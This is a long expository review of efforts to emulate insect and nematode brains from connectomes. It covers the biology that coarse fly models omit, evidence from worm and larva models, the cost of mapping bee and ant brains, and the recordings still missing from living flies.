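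A second smell channel makes strong vinegar less attractive, and hunger changes this channel through another neuropeptide, tachykinin. *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits* studied the two systems together by timing how long fed and starved flies took to find vinegar at different concentrations. According to *Endocrine cybernetics*, insulin-like hormones regulate both systems.

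Hunger also controls whether a fly acts on what it remembers. In a fed fly, certain dopamine neurons steadily suppress the output of the mushroom body, so the fly isn't attracted to an odour it has learned to associate with food. *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly* describes how hunger activates neurons that release neuropeptide F, which inhibits the dopamine neurons and lets the fly use the memory. A model with every synapse at the right strength but no hunger signal would contain this memory but act on it at the wrong times.

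Hormones can even direct a fixed sequence of movements. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) studied pupal ecdysis, when the developing fly sheds its old cuticle. The body releases several chemicals one after another, which act both as hormones and as neuromodulators in the brain. By finding the neurons that respond to each chemical, the team identified layers of the network controlling the sequence that are not apparent from the synapses alone.

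Coarse models have no daily cycle of sleep and waking. In real flies this cycle depends partly on gap junctions. *A new player in circadian networks* reports that reducing a gap-junction protein in the fly's clock neurons lengthens the cycle of activity and rest.

Researchers can use gene activity to map which cells could send and receive a modulator. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) did this for dopamine-like chemicals and some neuropeptides in the nematode, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped its neuropeptide signalling. Such a map doesn't show how much of each chemical there is at a given moment. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes tracking modulators across a brain as even harder than recording its electrical activity.

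### Synapses that change, and glia

Some synapses change so quickly that a fixed strength is wrong within seconds. In blowflies, sensory neurons in the wings and in the halteres, small balancing organs behind them, connect to steering motor neurons through both chemical synapses and gap junctions. *Sensory processing by motoneurons* estimates that during flight the chemical signal falls below a tenth of its initial strength after about 130 wingbeats, or 1.3 seconds. That study's model of flight control therefore includes only the gap junctions. A coarse model built from a connectome would instead keep the chemical synapses at full strength and leave out the gap junctions.

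Learning takes longer, and Minnick and colleagues' brain-and-cord model already includes a simple version of it, the punishment rule. The rule's effect depends on settings that the wiring doesn't provide. At a learning rate of 0.00001, all 20 simulated flies still approached the odour after training, but at three times that rate none did. The effect also depended on which synapses the rule could weaken. When it could weaken the Kenyon cells' synapses onto all the mushroom body's output neurons, rather than only some of them, most trained flies walked past the odour without turning towards or away from it.

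After the team corrected the smell code, the model reproduced one feature of real learning. Flies that learn to avoid one odour also avoid others that activate similar Kenyon cells. In the model, the output for an odour that shared three of the trained odour's five smell channels fell by 70 to 96% as much as the output for the trained odour, depending on the training strength. The output for an odour that shared none fell by 13 to 28% as much. A short rule for one class of synapse can therefore reproduce some of what real learning does, provided that someone has worked out where the dopamine acts.

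The case that an omission matters is weakest for glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons and clear away used transmitter. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists them among the features whose importance for emulation is still poorly understood. Connectomes show where many of the glia are, but a modeller would also need rules for how glia respond to neurons and affect them. None of the failures that Shiu's or Minnick's team explained came from missing glia, so for now their absence is only a possible problem.

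### Why separate repairs may not be enough

A defender of coarse models could accept all of this and propose to repair them one omission at a time. The sceptics' reply is a more general argument:

1. A fly's behaviour depends on the variables that coarse models omit.
2. Those variables interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others.
3. A fixed simplification in effect sets each omitted variable to one value.
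4. A simplification that works in one condition will therefore fail in others, where the variables have different values.

The evidence for the first premise is good, and there is some for the second. In the flight neurons, the effect of a gap junction depends on its own strength and on the cell's potassium channels. In the crab's heart ganglion, serotonin changes the circuit's output, while dopamine keeps the neurons synchronised, probably by acting on the gap junctions. *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions* reports that the two together change the output much as serotonin alone does but preserve the synchrony. Gap junction values measured without dopamine would be wrong for an animal that was releasing it.

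How much the argument matters in practice depends on how complicated the interactions are. If ten factors can each be high or low and they act independently, 11 experiments are enough, one as a baseline and one for each factor. If the factors also interact in pairs, researchers need 45 more. If every combination can have its own effect, researchers need 1,024 in all. The examples from flight and the crab's heart show that pairs interact, but not that a fly's behaviour depends on hundreds of separate combinations.

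The argument also applies only to a fixed simplification. A model in which a few of the omitted variables can change might still be simple.

### Why behaviour may tolerate the errors

Flies behave alike even though no two have identical wiring or cells, so their behaviour must tolerate some variation in both. In the flight neurons of eight flies, for example, the same few firing orders kept recurring, and the neurons took turns whether they fired slowly or quickly. The pattern persisted despite the loss of most of the Shab current and large reductions in inhibitory receptors. Hürkey and colleagues also found similar timing in other fly species. If a modeller underestimated the Shab current by half, the error might make no difference.

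Body temperature also varies, because a fly can't hold it constant as a mammal can. Ion channels generally work faster when warmer, so a warm fly's neurons have different electrical properties from a cool fly's. Pokusaeva and colleagues heated flies to 32 °C to switch off chemical synapses in chosen cells. Control flies, heated to the same temperature with those synapses intact, still turned against front-to-back motion.

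Coarse models can also tolerate some changes to their details. Changing every synapse strength by 30% had little effect on the accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' predictions. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick and colleagues removed neurons at random from their odour-seeking fly. It still reached an average of 2.5 of 3 odour sources with 20% of the candidate neurons gone, but only 0.3 with half of them gone. Many predictions about feeding and grooming already hold without any of the omitted biology, which suggests that behaviour does not depend delicately on all of it.

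A few slowly changing numbers may also be enough to represent the many molecules involved. Hunger changes at least two smell channels through two neuropeptides, but insulin-like hormones regulate both, so a model could use one hunger variable that turns one channel up and the other down. *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda* describes a similar method, in which a modulator multiplies the conductance of an ion channel by some factor, so the modeller doesn't have to simulate the reactions inside the cell. If dopamine at its full level multiplies a conductance by 0.6, and the effect is proportional to the level, half that level multiplies it by 0.8.

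In their simulated gait controller, Fyon and colleagues reduced a neuron even further, to three numbers describing its fast, slow and very slow responses to voltage. Each neuron had seven kinds of ion channel, but these three numbers were enough to predict whether it would fire steadily or in bursts. The controller switched the network from gallop to trot by adjusting neurons towards target values for these numbers, without changing the wiring. The wiring still limited the possible gaits, because a network with one controlling neuron for each rhythm instead of two couldn't gallop, however the modulators acted.

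### Tolerance in a fly and in a model

An animal may tolerate errors because it keeps correcting them. Suppose a property of a neuron should have the value 1, and some disturbance adds 0.5. If a feedback loop applies a correction nine times the size of the remaining error, that error is 0.5 / (1 + 9), or 0.05. The neuron would appear to hardly respond to the disturbance, but a model of it without the loop would keep the whole error of 0.5.

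Real nervous systems contain such loops. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* found that dopamine in the spiny lobster changes one ion current and also makes a second current depend on the neuron's activity. When the first current changes, so does the neuron's activity, which adjusts the second current until the ratio between the two is restored. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* proposes that modulators also reduce the differences between animals' circuits when several act together at moderate concentrations. A coarse model omits these modulators, so it omits part of what makes behaviour so stable.

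Fyon and colleagues' controller was reliable because it too responded to each neuron's current state. Their result supports the claim that a few variables can be enough, but only for models that include regulation.

Tolerance also varies with the animal's state and the kind of error. *Neuromodulation and Individuality* points out that a modulator can move a circuit into a range where large differences in some parameter hardly matter, or into one where small differences change behaviour a lot. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the fly coped with losing a random 20% of its neurons, but it could not reach any odour source after losing the 1% with the most synapses. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* found that models trained on the compass wiring failed when only the reconstruction of the map changed. Real flies evidently cope with wiring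 differences between individuals.

The robustness of living flies is therefore weak evidence that a model without regulation would work. Direct tests of how well a model tolerates errors are better evidence, and so far they support coarse models for short pathways such as feeding. For other behaviour, a model that includes some of the fly's regulation seems more promising than one that relies on its errors cancelling out.

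### Which behaviours depend on which details

A coarse model is most likely to work for behaviour that depends on a short pathway and on biology that stays constant. The table gives a rough ranking.

| Behaviour | Omitted biology it depends on | Prospects for a coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to strong sugar | Little, within one internal state | Good, since most predictions already hold |
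| Grooming the antennae | Little for the first steps | Good for starting to groom, untested for the full movement |
| Escape take-off | A gap junction from the giant fibre | Good once someone adds the junction |
| Steady flight | Weak gap junctions of the right strength, potassium channels | Fair after measurement, because both change little in flight |
| Shedding the cuticle | Hormones and neuropeptides released in sequence | Poor without the sequence |
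| Searching for food by smell | Insulin-like hormones and at least two neuropeptides | Poor across hunger levels, better with a hunger variable |
| Acting on a memory of food | Changed synapses, dopamine, neuropeptide F | Poor without both learning and hunger |
| Courtship | Mating state, arousal, memory of rejection | Poor, with many interacting states |

Models built from the wiring diagram usually reproduce reflexes and fixed motor patterns better than choices and memories, but not always. Shedding the cuticle is a fixed pattern, yet it needs hormones in the right order. Even the proboscis reflex depends on the fly's state, since a thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water and one that has drunk enough doesn't. In Shiu and colleagues' model, water makes the proboscis motor neuron fire, as if the fly were thirsty. In Minnick and colleagues' version it doesn't, as if the fly had drunk enough.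 Neither model can switch between the two states.

Activating the descending neuron DNp09 can make a fly run or freeze, depending on the fly's state. A model with one fixed response will therefore be wrong for some flies, even if its wiring is perfect.

Long-term memory and courtship each depend on several things the wiring diagram leaves out. Memories that last for days require cells to make new proteins, which point-neuron models don't represent. A courting male combines what he sees, smells and hears with his arousal and his past experience with females. Minnick and colleagues tested one courtship pathway, and it failed the comparison with its rewired control.

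### An experiment that could decide

Minnick and colleagues propose adding missing features to their model one at a time and repeating the same tests after each. These features include realistic background activity, mapped gap junctions, synapse strengths that differ by transmitter, and punishment signals from the model's own dopamine neurons. The tests would show which additions help but could miss interactions between them. To find those, researchers would also have to add features in pairs and compare each pair's combined effect with the one expected from their separate effects.

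Hunger would be a good test of the larger dispute, because it alters many behaviours and researchers already know several of the cells it acts on. Modellers would first fit a coarse model to fed flies. They would then add a single hunger variable acting on the two vinegar channels and on the dopamine neurons that suppress food memories. They would set the strengths of these three effects using hungry flies' responses to weak vinegar, strong vinegar and one remembered odour.

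After that, nobody could adjust the model. It would have to predict how hungry flies respond to other concentrations, whether they act on other food memories, and how they choose between a food smell and a threat. The experimenters would also block the sNPF receptor and warm the flies, separately and together, and make the same changes in the model. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* recommends a similar standard, judging a simplified model partly by which interventions it can still represent.

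Flies vary, so no model can predict their behaviour perfectly. A fair target is the accuracy achieved by using one group of hungry flies to predict the behaviour of another. If the model came close to that and control models with rewired connections did not, a few slow variables would be enough to move a coarse model from one internal state to another. If each new behaviour or combination of changes needed another fitted number, the sceptics would be right that the simplification doesn't generalise, even if modellers could fix each failure afterwards.

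## Evidence from the worm, the fly larva and the bee

Nobody has yet built a validated emulation of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, roughly one for every 460 in the fly's brain. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so enough computing power for a point-neuron worm has existed for as long as the wiring diagram. This suggests that the number of neurons is not the main obstacle to emulating a fly.

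### Attempts to build a virtual worm

The first attempts to model the worm lacked data on how its neurons behave. Asterisk traces these attempts to a 1991 model of crawling. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's motor circuits that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The group didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response, which means the response was fitted rather than predicted.

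David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to get the missing data by using light to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012.

OpenWorm, which also began in 2011, relies on volunteers and aims to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a range of environments (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015, *The OpenWorm Project*). Its February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a working model with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. The neurons' ion channels are based on measurements of muscle. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. OpenWorm reports that the model's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's, but a crawling worm takes at least about a second to complete one wave,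 so the frequency can't come from a standard run. According to the roadmap, the software for automatically checking movement is also broken. Signals pass from the model's neurons to its body but not back, so the virtual worm can't sense what it touches. OpenWorm planned to add 128 distinct classes of neuron and a sense of touch during 2026.

BAAIWorm has a closed loop. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model has 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's total, and 14 types of ion channel. Each neuron is divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The virtual worm crawls in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

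The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes how the team chose the parameters. They checked model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones and set the parameters of the other neurons by grouping those with similar functions. A program then adjusted the synapses, without strictly following the known transmitters, until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. To measure the match, the team compared how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the worms, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 per pair. Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions impaired its forward movement, so the network contributes to the crawling. But many other sets of synapse strengths might match the recordings equally well.

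Neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm meets the 2025 report's minimum for a brain emulation. OpenWorm includes every neuron but makes them all the same, and BAAIWorm models neurons in detail but includes fewer than half of them. Other models succeed on narrower tasks. *modWorm*, the software presented in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the complete connectome with a simulated body and reproduces crawling, turning and avoidance when a user stimulates the right neurons. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) fits a model of about 15 neurons to recordings and reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and backing up.

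### How signals spread through a living worm

The worm is also the animal in which researchers have most thoroughly compared the wiring with the signals it carries. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used a focused laser to activate one neuron in a worm's head every 30 seconds and recorded how the other neurons responded. Their sensor glows when calcium rises in a cell, as it does when a neuron is active. Across 113 worms, they collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

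Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met the team's strict criterion for a signal passing from one neuron to the other. Directly connected pairs were more likely to meet it than distant ones, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no signal.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole experiment with a model that included every route through the connectome. It used synapse counts for the strengths of connections and gene activity for their signs. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. However, the model predicted the size of each response less accurately than guessing the same average value for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

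Part of the gap comes from neuropeptides, chemicals that neurons release outside synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. But when the team activated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the model predicted they would stay quiet. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides properly. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that exchanged signals in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, so neuropeptides can act quickly as well as adjust circuits slowly.

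The experiment has its own limits. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the recordings possible also made the worms sluggish. When free to crawl, they moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses to the same stimulation also varied between trials and between worms, and the atlas averages them.

### The wiring becomes useful once a model fits its strengths

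A later model from the same laboratory did much better with the same connectome. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, each neuron's next state is a weighted sum of the current states of the neurons that connect to it, plus noise. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings made while they activated neurons, then tested the model on worms left out of the fitting. It predicted responses 92% as well as one group of worms' responses predicted another group's. For example, if the prediction from one group to another scored 0.50, the model would score 0.46.

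Models with a shuffled connectome did far worse than those with the real one, and allowing connections that the real connectome lacks didn't improve the predictions. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concluded in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires". His colleague Matthew Creamer added that signals outside synapses may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons.

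A fitted model may hide such signals. Suppose neuron A affects neuron D only through a neuropeptide, but a chain of weak synapses also runs from A through B and C to D. The fitting program can strengthen the chain until D responds correctly. The model then matches the recordings, but it will wrongly predict that D still responds in a mutant without the neuropeptide. Testing the model on Randi's mutants would be a good way to find such errors.

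The worm results count against relying on synapse counts alone, as untrained fly models do. They support keeping the wiring and fitting the connection strengths to experiments that activate neurons. The results may not fully apply to flies, however. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides can act quickly in the worm because it is so small, and that diffusion may work less well in larger brains. Shiu and colleagues' untrained model also did predict feeding in flies. But nobody has made a comparable atlas of a fly's brain, so the same disagreement could exist there unnoticed.

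### Was the worm just unlucky?

Defenders of brain emulation reply that the worm is harder to emulate than its neuron count suggests. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width each second, while the body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. He says the best recordings cover about half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. The second figure looks too low, because the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which he helped write, describes recordings of about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms. That is about half the nervous system, though each recording lasted only 16 minutes, at fewer than two images a second.

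When OpenWorm began, nobody could have collected the data it needed. Electrodes can measure a neuron's voltage precisely, but researchers have to cut through the worm's tough skin to reach the cell, and according to Asterisk, the practical limit is about three neurons at a time. Most of the optical tools are recent. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, good calcium sensors arrived between 2013 and 2015, and the colour-coded strain that lets them identify each neuron in a recording came in 2021.

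Money and organisation were also lacking. OpenWorm's longtime leader, Stephen Larson, called in 2021 for an institute devoted to the worm, but none existed by 2025. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes activating every neuron, alone and in groups, to build a full map of how each one affects the others. A 2023 version of this plan assumed thousands of hours of experiments, and its backers hadn't published a budget when the 2025 report came out.

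Even 300 neurons may require a lot of data. The 2025 report describes general-purpose neural networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model that starts from the connectome might need far fewer worms, since these networks had to learn everything from the recordings.

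These difficulties explain most of the slow progress in emulating the worm before about 2021, but less of it since then. Scientists now have the connectomes of several individual worms, gene activity for each type of neuron and Randi's atlas, yet the most complete virtual worm still has 302 identical neurons. The main reason is probably that too few people work on the problem. No well-funded team has yet tried to emulate the worm with adequate data, so its history is only weak evidence that brain emulation is impossible.

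The failure to emulate the worm is still strong evidence that a wiring diagram and a fast computer aren't enough. If missing data explains that failure, we should expect the same problem in the fly, which has hundreds of times as many neurons to measure. Researchers would still have to make those measurements, although the fly makes them easier in some ways. An experimenter can hold its stiff head still while it walks, and each of its main connectomes comes from one animal, while the 1986 worm diagram combined five.

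### An untuned model of the larva's brain

The fly larva's brain is between the worm's and the adult fly's in size. It has 3,013 neurons and 111,243 connections, which researchers mapped in 2023. The larva crawls, navigates and learns to associate smells with rewards and punishments. A point-neuron model of its brain needs only about 0.3 billion FLOP/s at the usual time step.

In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (June 2026), Therianos simulated this wiring without fitting any neuron's properties. The model covers the 2,825 neurons that can all reach one another through chains of synapses. At each step, every neuron keeps part of its previous activity and adds the weighted sum of its inputs, with a ceiling on how strongly it can respond. Therianos scaled all the connections by one factor so that activity would eventually fade, and fed random noise into 80 input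 neurons. He then compared the result with 1,000 rewired copies, in which each neuron kept its number of partners and its total output.

The overall strength and variety of the activity hardly depended on the exact wiring. One measure compares the largest growth in activity possible in a single step with the growth over the long run. It was 1.33 for the larva, 1.31 for the rewired copies and 2.08 for a fully random network. Some of the agreement between the larva and the copies was inevitable, because the rewiring preserved each neuron's total output. But the number of independent patterns the network could sustain was also nearly the same in both, and the rewiring didn't guarantee that.

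Where the activity went depended heavily on the exact wiring:

| Network | Share of neurons that became active |
|---|---|
| Larval connectome | 20% |
| Rewired within and between cell classes, keeping the number of connections for each pair of classes | 39% |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number of partners and total output | 67% |
| Fully random | 100% |

With the real wiring, activity stayed mostly in the smell pathway. Only 6.5% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells became active, compared with about 95% when Therianos shuffled connections within cell classes. The pattern also held when he assigned excitatory and inhibitory signs to the neurons in 20 different ways.

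This resembles Guan and colleagues' finding that rewired leg circuits still produce a rhythm but lose the coordination between opposing muscles. In both cases, the network's general statistics determine roughly how active it is, while the exact connections determine which neurons take part. A modeller who checks only average firing rates could therefore accept a network with the wrong wiring.

The quiet Kenyon cells in Therianos's model are only limited reassurance, because his scaling rules out activity that sustains itself. His model couldn't have failed as Minnick and colleagues' untuned model of the adult did, where any smell set off most of the Kenyon cells and kept them firing. The noise also entered the smell pathway after the receptor neurons, and Therianos makes no claim about activity in a living larva. His result is good evidence that the wiring carries information about routes,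 but it doesn't establish that an untuned model gets the larva's activity right.

### Is the larva a better first target?

The adult fly's brain has 46 times as many neurons as the larva's and about 135 times as many connections to fit. The larva's translucent body also helps with imaging, and many of the genetic tools that fly researchers use to label, activate and silence neurons work in larvae too. A laboratory could plausibly activate every type of neuron in the larva's brain and record the effects, as Randi and colleagues did for the worm. The same experiment in an adult fly would take far more work.

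The larva also has drawbacks. Its soft body stretches and bends as it crawls, so tracking its neurons poses some of the same problems as in the worm. The 2023 map covers the brain of a newly hatched larva but not the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for crawling. The larva and its neurons also grow quickly, so a model built from that map would soon no longer match the animal. For the adult fly, researchers have complete maps of the brain and nerve cord, decades of recordings from the visual system, and detailed virtual bodies. The adult also has a wider range of behavior, which makes a successful emulation more impressive and gives researchers more ways to test it.

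The larva is probably the better choice for testing whether emulation works at all. If an adult model fails, its builders can blame the thousands of cell types that nobody has measured. Missing measurements could not explain the failure of a larval model built after nearly every neuron had been measured, so the failure would point to a problem with the neuron model or to biology the model left out. The adult is the better choice for anyone who wants a wide range of behaviour soon and can accept errors in much of it.

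### Mosquitoes, ants and bees

Larger insect brains wouldn't need much more computing than the fly's. The table multiplies rough neuron counts by 100,000 operations per neuron per second, the same rate used for the fly. Neuron counts for ants vary widely between species.

| Brain | Neurons | Point-neuron model, billions of FLOP/s | Multiple of the adult fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva | 3,013 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
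| Adult fly | 139,255 | 14 | 1 |
| Mosquito | about 220,000 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Ant | about 250,000 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | up to 100 | up to 7 |

The mosquito may have closer to 1.1 times as many neurons as the fly, because the method used to count its neurons gives about 200,000 for the fly. In principle, one GPU could run even a detailed emulation of a bee's brain. If the bee has as many synapses per neuron as the fly and the model uses one compartment per synapse, the emulation would need about 420 trillion FLOP/s, or 40% of the GPU's peak.

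Mapping the wiring is a bigger obstacle. Therianos's June 2026 list of small brains with complete connectomes includes only one insect, *Drosophila*, as larva and adult. Partial maps exist for other insects, including one of the bumblebee's central complex. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per reconstructed neuron. At that price, reconstructing a mosquito or ant brain would cost about $20 million to $25 million, and a honeybee brain nearly $100 million. Proofreading the honeybee brain would take 230 to 310 person-years if each neuron took as long as in the adult fly maps.

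Even with a connectome, researchers would struggle to test a model of a bee's brain. Shiu and colleagues could check their predictions because fly researchers have many strains in which light activates one chosen cell type. Ant and bee researchers have no comparable collection, and making one for honeybees would be slow because breeders have to genetically alter queens and maintain each strain as a colony. Schons notes that recording methods often don't transfer between species, since some animals lack the genetic tools, others don't tolerate being held under a microscope, and some have neurons too deep for light to reach. The depth limit is about three-quarters of a millimetre, according to Asterisk, and a honeybee's brain exceeds it while a fly's does not.

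After the fly's brain, the mosquito's is the most likely to be emulated next. Mosquitoes belong to the same order of insects, their brains have a similar layout and size, and laboratories can already breed genetically modified strains of the yellow fever mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*. Modellers could start with values measured in matching fly neurons and correct them where the two species differ. Ants would probably come next, starting with the clonal raider ant. Its workers reproduce without mating, so one modified ant can produce a strain of nearly identical ants. Honeybees would come last, although their dances and memory for places make them perhaps the most interesting to emulate.

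## The measurements still missing from living flies

Researchers have measured surprisingly little of what happens inside a living fly's brain, even though models of mosquitoes and bees would be based on much of the same biology. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore blame the slow progress of brain emulation on missing data rather than on hardware or algorithms. One GPU can already run a fly model that includes neurons' branches and ion channels, and gradient methods can adjust millions of parameters at once, but neither helps much without recordings to fit the parameters to.

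The best recording of single neurons in an adult fly, which Schaffer and colleagues made in 2023, followed about 1,500 neurons at 8 to 12 images a second, according to Schons. An hour at that speed gives roughly 54 million numbers, more than the 15 million connection strengths to be estimated, but they come from only about 1% of the brain's neurons. If those neurons were a random sample, the recording would include both ends of only about 1,700 connections. The true number is probably higher because neighbouring neurons connect more often than distant ones, but nearly all of the 15 million connections would still have at least one end outside the recording.

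Nobody has good data on even the average firing rate of neurons in a fly's brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates an upper limit from the brain's oxygen use, which is enough to make about 5.1 × 10^12 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. A spike uses about 9 million of these molecules, judging by a blowfly neuron. If all the ATP went to spikes, each of the brain's 140,000 neurons could fire about 4 times per second on average. The real average must be lower because synapses and resting neurons also use energy. Because good data are missing, Minnick and colleagues had to guess the background activity in their brain-and-cord model.

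### Recording from an adult fly

Most recordings from flies use calcium imaging, the method Randi and colleagues used in worms, which makes active neurons glow. The glow lasts much longer than a spike, so spikes that come close together blur into one signal. Inhibition of a neuron that was already silent usually doesn't show up. Voltage imaging uses a protein whose brightness changes with the membrane potential. It can in principle show single spikes and inhibition, but the signal is much weaker.

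Schons's target for a full recording is 200 samples per neuron per second, or about 28 million samples a second for the whole brain. Schaffer's recording reached at most 18,000 samples a second, less than a thousandth of that. The table compares a full recording with the main whole-brain and large-volume recordings in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, all of which come from flies with their heads held still.

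| Method | Part of the brain | Images per second | Separates single neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-field microscopy, calcium | About 90% by volume | About 100 | No |
| Light-field microscopy, voltage | A considerable part | 200 | No |
| SCAPE, a fast light-sheet method | Upper third, about 1,500 neurons | 8–12 | Yes |
| Two-photon microscopy, faster version | All | 28 | No |
| Two-photon microscopy, slower version | All | 1.8 | No |
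| Full recording | All | 200 | Yes |

Aimon, Katsuki and colleagues (2019), in *Fast near-whole–brain imaging in adult Drosophila during responses to stimuli and behavior*, used light-field microscopy, which is fast because it captures a whole volume in one exposure, but its images are too coarse to tell neighbouring cells apart. The faster two-photon recording, by Gauthey and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to combining speed with coverage. It caught brief responses to sound that slower methods had missed. Schons estimates that each point in its images covers about ten times too much tissue to separate single neurons reliably. At 28 images a second, it is also seven times too slow, so a full recording would need about 70 times as many measurements per second.

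Long recordings cover far fewer cells. Aragon and colleagues recorded continuously for 12 hours through the intact cuticle, the fly's outer skeleton, but only from bright neurons near the surface. Flores-Valle and colleagues recorded for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, for a total of more than 15 hours. Huang and colleagues used a laser to cut a window into the cuticle, which let them return to the same fly for up to 50 days. Fitting a model to hunger, sleep and learning requires recordings this long from most of the brain.

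None of the recordings the report collected comes from a freely moving fly. A fly with a fixed head can walk on a ball or beat its wings, and Schnell and colleagues recorded four or five pairs of descending neurons during such tethered flight. But a fixed fly can't fight, and it can court only in a restricted way. So far, researchers can therefore record many neurons only during simple behaviour, and they have to watch complex behaviour without recording.

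Researchers have tested fluorescent sensors for acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin in flies. But tools for tracking neuropeptides in a living fly are still at an early stage, and flies have about 50 neuropeptide genes and a similar number of neuropeptide receptors.

### Air tubes, small cells and faint light

Two-photon microscopes can image 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain. A fly's brain is less than a third of a millimetre thick, but through the intact cuticle these microscopes often produce poor images beyond a depth of about 0.1 millimetres. This is largely because of the tracheae, the branching air-filled tubes that carry oxygen to the fly's tissues. Light bends sharply where it passes between air and wet tissue, so the tubes scatter the light in ordinary fluorescence microscopes and distort the focus of two-photon ones.

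Removing the cuticle and the air tubes near the surface extends two-photon imaging to a depth of between 0.12 and 0.245 millimetres. That is deep enough for whole-brain images, but the tubes supply the brain with oxygen, so removing them presumably limits how long the fly stays healthy. Three-photon microscopy uses light that scatters less and may reach deep neurons with less surgery, though it is often slower.

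Fly neurons are also small. Most cell bodies in the central brain are 2 to 6 micrometres across, and the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body are 2 to 3 micrometres across and tightly clustered. Faster imaging makes small cells harder to see because each image collects less light. Suppose a microscope collects 400 photons from a neuron in each image at 10 images a second. The count varies randomly by about its square root, which is 20 photons, or 5%. At 200 images a second, the microscope collects only 20 photons per image from the same neuron, and the variation rises to 22%, enough to hide a small change in brightness. A stronger laser would help, but it also heats and damages the tissue.

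The fly's anatomy offers a partial way round these problems. The cell bodies of its neurons form a rind around the brain, with the branches and synapses inside. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests recording from the cell bodies, where few air tubes lie in the microscope's path, and then scanning the same brain to find out which neuron each cell body belongs to. Existing microscopes might be able to cover most of the brain this way. But a fly's cell body sits off to one side of the signal's path, so its activity may be a weakened copy of the activity in the branches.

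### Measuring causes

Even a full recording of neural activity isn't enough, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Experimenters also have to switch neurons on and off. The fly suits this better than most animals, since red light passes through its cuticle and researchers have strains for targeting single cell types. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman tested 70 pairs of cell types in the fly's navigation centre by activating one type in each pair and recording from the other (*Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, 2018).

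Silencing neurons can also improve a model directly. Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in courting males, one type at a time, and filmed 459 pairs of flies. They then trained an artificial network with one unit for each type, setting a unit to zero whenever the training data came from flies with the matching type silenced. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a correlation of 35% between the model's units and later recordings from real neurons, although the training had used only behaviour. This is a modest match, but training only on normal flies would have done much less to make each unit correspond to the right type of neuron.

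Pospisil and colleagues want to extend this kind of experiment to the whole brain. Their goal, which they set out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, is a map of how strongly each neuron affects each other one. A laser flashes at random onto neuron X while a microscope records X and a possible target, Y. The estimated effect is:

> effect of X on Y = (average change in Y just after a flash) / (average change in X during a flash)

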